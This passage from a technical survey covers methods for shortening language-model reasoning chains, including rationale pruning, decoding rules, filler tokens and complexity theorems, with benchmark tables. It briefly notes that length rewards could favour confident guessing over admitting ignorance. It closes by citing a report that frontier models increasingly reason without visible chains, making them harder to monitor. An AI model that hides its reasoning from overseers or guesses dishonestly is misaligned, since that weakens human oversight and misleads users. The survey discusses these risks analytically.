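Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Verbosity-Aware Rationale Reduction*, shorten the chains from which a model learns. Let $R$ be a chain, $R'$ the same chain without one sentence, $x$ the question and $y$ the right answer. They call the following quantity verbosity:

$$V(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid R', x)}{p(y \mid R, x)}$$

If deleting a sentence raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.84, $V$ is 0.05 and the sentence can be deleted. If the probability drops to 0.60, $V$ is −0.29 and the program keeps the sentence. A stricter version also calculates $V$ for some wrong answers, and keeps the sentence if deleting it raises their probability more than the right answer's. The program tests sentences from the start of the chain, and may delete more of them as training proceeds.

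| Mistral 7B trained on | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chains | 55.3% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Chains shortened by the strict test | 55.0% | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| Chains with random sentences removed | 25.9% | 74.8% | 74.1% |

Across five datasets and all the models tested, the method improved accuracy by an average of 7.71 per cent while using about a fifth fewer tokens. Mistral 7B gained only 2 points on average, so the smaller models account for most of the improvement. Choosing the right sentences to delete was essential. Deleting the first sentence of every chain without testing it lowered GSM8K accuracy to 38.4 per cent, even though early sentences were the most redundant on average.

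This is some evidence that training on redundant sentences harms a model. But the generated chains averaged about 40 to 120 tokens, and a method that works on a few sentences may not work on the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model writes.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Prompting | Training | Decoding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text input | Weights | Control of generation, often token probabilities |
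| Main cost | A few input tokens | A training run for each model | Extra work on every answer |
| Control for each question | A guessed limit or the model's own estimate | Learned from sampled answers | Signals in the current chain |

Prompting is the only method available to everyone who uses a closed model. Training a small model can be inexpensive. Dumitru and colleagues needed about 20 GPU-hours and less than $9 in judging fees for one with 1.5 billion weights. Training also adds no computation when the model answers, whereas generating trial answers for early exit can use up much of the computation that early exit saves.

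A prompt can set a different token budget for each question by having the model estimate it. *Stop Overthinking* (2025) lists a method that asks the model for the minimum number of tokens a question needs, then tells it to use fewer than that. This budget is fixed before the reasoning starts, whereas a decoding rule can respond during the reasoning when the model makes a mistake or has already settled on an answer.

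Models trained to reason briefly on mathematics alone also reason more briefly on other subjects, but the reduction varies. SmartThinker cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's tokens by 27 per cent on general knowledge, programming and a further mathematics set, with slightly higher accuracy. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests, the version without summaries used 45 per cent fewer tokens on commonsense questions, but only 8 per cent fewer on programming and 14 per cent fewer on long documents, where it also scored up to 2 points lower. Settings for decoding rules can also fail on a new model or task.

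Direct comparisons of accuracy are scarce. SmartThinker far outperformed cutting chains off at a fixed length, but that is the crudest decoding rule, and its results here may be faulty. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's full chains averaged 6,680 tokens, yet a cutoff at 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy from 97.0 to 43.0 per cent, slightly below the result for a cutoff at 4,000.

None of these studies compares a trained model with DEER, PUMA or CALM, and none compares all three routes on the same model. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SmartThinker saved 36 per cent of the tokens and CALM 21 to 25 per cent, both with slightly higher accuracy but on different benchmarks. Training probably saves more at equal accuracy. The savings from using prompts and hints together suggest that the routes can also be combined.

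### Hallucination under a length reward

No study has yet shown that prompting or training models to reason briefly reduces hallucination as well as length. Nayab and colleagues leave the question to future work. Dumitru and colleagues give hallucinated steps as a reason for shortening chains, but their main results cover only accuracy and length. Their most concise model's accuracy fell from 25.8 to 18.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the model invented more facts. Training did reduce invented objects and tools in experiments by Kong and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, but it rewarded grounding or admitting that a tool was missing, not brevity.

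A length reward could make models guess more. Under the basic formula, "I don't know" scores no more than a wrong answer of the same length. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 points more on average, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer lost 1 point and a refusal scored 0, the same guess would average −0.90 before any length penalty, and training would favour the refusal.

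## What a shortened chain can lose

Most of the rules and training methods described so far reduced accuracy on some task when they shortened chains. One reason is that a written step is part of the model's computation, whether or not it tells a reader anything new. Without that step, the model has to do the same work elsewhere, which may not be possible.

### A written step as computation

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only results from the layers below. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer input lets the model do more computations in parallel, but no more in sequence. To do more in sequence, the model has to write a token and read it back, which starts another pass through all the layers.

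Suppose a coin lies under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups two at a time. A model can track the coin by writing its position after every swap:

| Swap | Start | 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin's position | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Each entry takes one update, which applies the next swap to the previous position. If the 2 after the fourth swap is removed, the model has to start from 5, work out that the fourth swap moves the coin to 2, and apply the fifth swap, all in one pass. If it writes only the final position, it has to do all six updates in one pass.

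The second 5 records that the model has dealt with the third swap, which doesn't move the coin. If a rule removed that 5 as a repetition, the model would have to handle two swaps in the next step.

Skipping entries also makes a step harder to learn. With five positions and ten possible swaps, a step that makes one update has 50 cases, while a step that makes two has 500.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a harder version of this puzzle, equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Models that wrote every intermediate orientation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished chains with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Without a chain, a two-layer model could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer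 model about 110.

Models trained to write only some of the intermediate orientations did no better than guessing. Limited depth can't fully explain this, because a four-layer model tracked about 30 rotations in one pass when its training supplied the right orientation after each one. The reason may be the number of cases in each step, which rises from 3,600 when a step covers one rotation to 216,000 when it covers two.

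Models can skip more steps on simpler tasks. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The models succeeded when their chains kept every second or third running result, but not when the chains kept far fewer.

### What the theorems prove

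*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate any circuit of $T$ logical operations by writing roughly $T$ tokens. Each token records the result of one operation. To produce each one, the model looks up the two earlier results that the operation needs and combines them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how a transformer's abilities grow with the length of its chain, for an input of length $n$:

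| Length of chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class in CRANE's theorem |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most, but still not whether one-way flights connect two cities |
| Proportional to n | Any task that tracks a fixed number of possible states, such as the coin puzzle |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

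The differences between the rows depend on widely believed but unproved conjectures, and the constructions use an idealised form of attention.

These theorems show that a suitable transformer exists. He and colleagues instead prove limits for any transformer, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth can reach. If a program replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling. They also consider a fixed-depth program that tries to imitate the model's chains, and show that

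$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta$$

where $\eta$ measures how far the imitations differ from the real chains, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). If a model scores 95 per cent on a task with a ceiling of 40 per cent, $\eta$ is at least 0.55. No shortcut of fixed depth can then write chains much like the model's own.

Their third theorem concerns the final answer, which the model produces in one pass, so the answer must be easy to extract by the end of the chain. In tests on MATH-500 and AIME, shuffling the sentences of finished chains changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, although the models could hardly have reasoned in the shuffled order.

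This weakens the evidence from deleting steps. When Fang and colleagues removed about 70 per cent of each finished chain with little loss, they measured how much text the model needed to read. The model may have needed some of the deleted text to write the steps that remained. Nikankin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by keeping only shortened chains that the model was fairly likely to write.

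Replacing whole chains with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points for four reasoning models, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 82 points. When Qwen3-32B had only the first half of each AIME 2024 chain, it answered 33 per cent of the questions correctly. The right answer had already appeared in about 38 per cent of these half-chains.

None of this proves that every sentence in a chain matters. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, and nobody knows the ceiling for a benchmark such as AIME. He et al. also say that a chain can be compressed to only the steps that rely on earlier steps. In the coin puzzle, every entry is such a step, but a remark such as "Hmm, let me think" could be removed.

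### The fewest tokens a task needs

For some tasks, the shortest possible chain grows with the input. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves this for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list that match a third, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The proofs use a simplified model that limits how much information can pass from one part of the text to the rest while a transformer produces a token.

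The proof constructs two inputs that have different answers but that the simplified model cannot distinguish at any step of a short chain. The model then produces the same chain and answer for both, so at least one answer must be wrong. Amiri and colleagues prove similar limits for multiplication and for finding a median, using a different simplification of attention.

Some tasks need far fewer reasoning tokens than their inputs contain. For example, if each entry in a list gives the position of another entry and the task is to follow five of these links, five tokens are enough however long the list is.

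These theorems give only the rate at which the required number of tokens grows with the input, so they can't show how much of an 8,000-token chain is necessary. A task counts as linear whether it needs one token for every hundred items or a hundred tokens for every item.

Experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues give some idea of how far reasoning can be shortened before accuracy falls. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell towards chance as the inputs grew. At every other reasoning setting, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in line with the input. The researchers also switched reasoning off and asked the model to write out its steps in a set number of words. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too short for larger inputs. With 200 words, the model was nearly perfect on the matching and path tasks even at the largest size tested, and the researchers conclude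 that its own reasoning had been considerably longer than necessary.

A word limit that works on small inputs can be too strict for large ones. But enough room to reason doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When told to count ones step by step, GPT-5.2 often refused or skipped the steps and gave a wrong total.

### Meaningless text that helps

Even meaningless text can help a model compute. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether a list contains three codes that add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualifies because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do their second digits. The model could not solve long lists when answering at once, but it reached 100 per cent accuracy when a row of dots came before the answer.

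The dots gave the model extra positions at which to compute. At each dot, one layer could add a different pair of codes, and the next could look for a third code to complete the sum. The model learned to do this only when its training included written chains that listed the sums of pairs, and not from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results. Models at the time also seemed unable to use filler without being trained to, since it did not improve the results of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

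Some later models benefit without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer arithmetic problems without a reasoning chain. The prompt contained either the question once, the question followed by the numbers from 1 to 100, or the question ten times:

| Model | Question once | With counting | Question ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
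| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The last column matters most for the argument about noise, because nine of the ten copies are redundant. The extra copies still raised accuracy by 8 to 17 points for four of the five models. Counting helped less reliably and considerably lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

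In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested whether models compute at filler positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. The researchers could read intermediate results from the models' internal states at the filler positions. Copying DeepSeek V3's stored states at those positions from one problem into another changed the answer in 35 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent the model gave the answer to the other problem, so it was evidently doing some of its computation there.

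However, filler can't replace a chain of dependent steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth with filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, so filler adds width but not depth. When He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the orientation puzzle in words, Qwen3-32B used its own chain to solve 62 per cent of the problems with four rotations. With filler instead of a chain, no model exceeded 3 per cent at any length.

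All these experiments added text for models that otherwise had to answer immediately. A chain of several thousand tokens already gives the model many positions at which to compute, so removing a few repetitions might not hurt accuracy. The results still show that a sentence can contribute to the answer without adding information, and a rule that scores sentences by their content would not account for that contribution.

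### Checks that find nothing

A recheck looks redundant whenever the first result was right, but that may only become clear after the recheck. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the rechecks that reasoning models made on competition mathematics. About 85 to 95 per cent only confirmed an earlier result, and the rest corrected an error.

Even a low rate of correction can matter in a long chain. If a chain contains ten rechecks and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of correcting something, the chance of at least one correction is 65 per cent. Removing all ten rechecks would cut, on average, nine that find nothing and one that makes a correction.

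Rechecking a complete answer seems to be less useful. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that after a model first states a candidate answer, usually fewer than 2 per cent of its reflections change a wrong answer to a right one. Both studies also find that models reflect more on easier problems, where there are probably fewer errors to find.

Long and colleagues therefore tried to suppress only the rechecks least likely to help. They collected earlier rechecks by the same model and recorded whether each had corrected an error. During a new chain, a small classifier detects the start of a recheck, and the program retrieves similar cases from these records. If most of those cases corrected no error, the program inserts a short instruction to move on. This saved up to 20.3 per cent of tokens with similar accuracy.

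The method improves on a ban on "Wait" because it depends on what the model is checking, such as a derivative, and doesn't affect changes of strategy. This matters if doubts help models recover from mistakes, as von Recum and colleagues' experiments suggest. But a collection of past cases can't show whether the derivative being checked is wrong.

### Making a model continue

Some models stop too soon, and a decoding rule can also counter this. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) propose adaptive injection decoding. At each position, the program checks whether the token that ends the output is among the model's few most probable candidates. The first time it is, the program inserts "Well" instead and lets the model continue. After that, the model can stop normally.

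They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model, with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". The table shows accuracy before and after adding the rule:

| Model and prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 15.6 → 50.6% | 7.0 → 34.6% | 26.4 → 30.1% | 22.7 → 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 77.2 → 78.3% | 48.9 → 34.3% | 24.3 → 45.3% | 39.9 → 43.4% |
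| Gemma 7B, plain | 10.0 → 15.0% | 49.0 → 45.3% | 31.9 → 34.8% | 25.3 → 27.8% |
| Gemma 7B, step by step | 46.1 → 73.3% | 38.6 → 44.8% | 19.4 → 23.4% | 31.4 → 40.3% |
| Mistral 7B, plain | 16.1 → 27.8% | 7.7 → 15.3% | 23.6 → 25.6% | 19.3 → 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B, step by step | 29.4 → 37.2% | 17.2 → 15.4% | 16.3 → 36.8% | 21.0 → 28.4% |

Average accuracy rose in every row, but much of the gain probably came from getting the models to answer at all. Jin and colleagues found that, without the rule, 58 per cent of Llama's wrong answers on GSM8K were empty and another 32 per cent contained no reasoning. Only 5 per cent began to reason but did not finish. Even the improved StrategyQA scores are below what guessing would achieve on its yes-or-no questions.

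The choice of inserted word also affected accuracy. On MultiArith, Llama scored 50.6 per cent with "Well" and 49.4 with "So", but only 21.1 with "Wait" and 17.8 with "But". The researchers chose "Well" partly because of this test, so Llama's gain on MultiArith may be somewhat overstated.

The rule lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by almost 15 points when the prompt already asked for steps. This is probably because the end token is also a likely candidate when the model has finished properly, so the rule makes the model continue past a complete solution. Early exit has the opposite problem. It can stop the model too soon, because a trial answer can become stable before the model has finished reasoning.

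By Zhou, Rong and Lin's comparison, continuing the chain improves accuracy only if the final answer is more likely to be right than an immediate one. In the coin puzzle, the program could check this by counting swaps and entries. Once the chain has an entry for every swap, further reasoning can at most correct a mistake. If there are 40 swaps and only four entries, the model would have to make 36 updates in one pass to answer immediately, so it should continue. The number of steps needed is rarely clear from an ordinary question, so a program usually has to rely on indirect signals.

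Inserting a word that prompts the model to continue makes most sense for models that often end their output before reasoning at all. Stopping the chain works better for a reasoning model that has worked out its answer or is stuck in a loop. When the signals are unclear, a milder rule such as CALM's ban on transition words is safer.

A shorter chain also leaves human overseers less to read. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.
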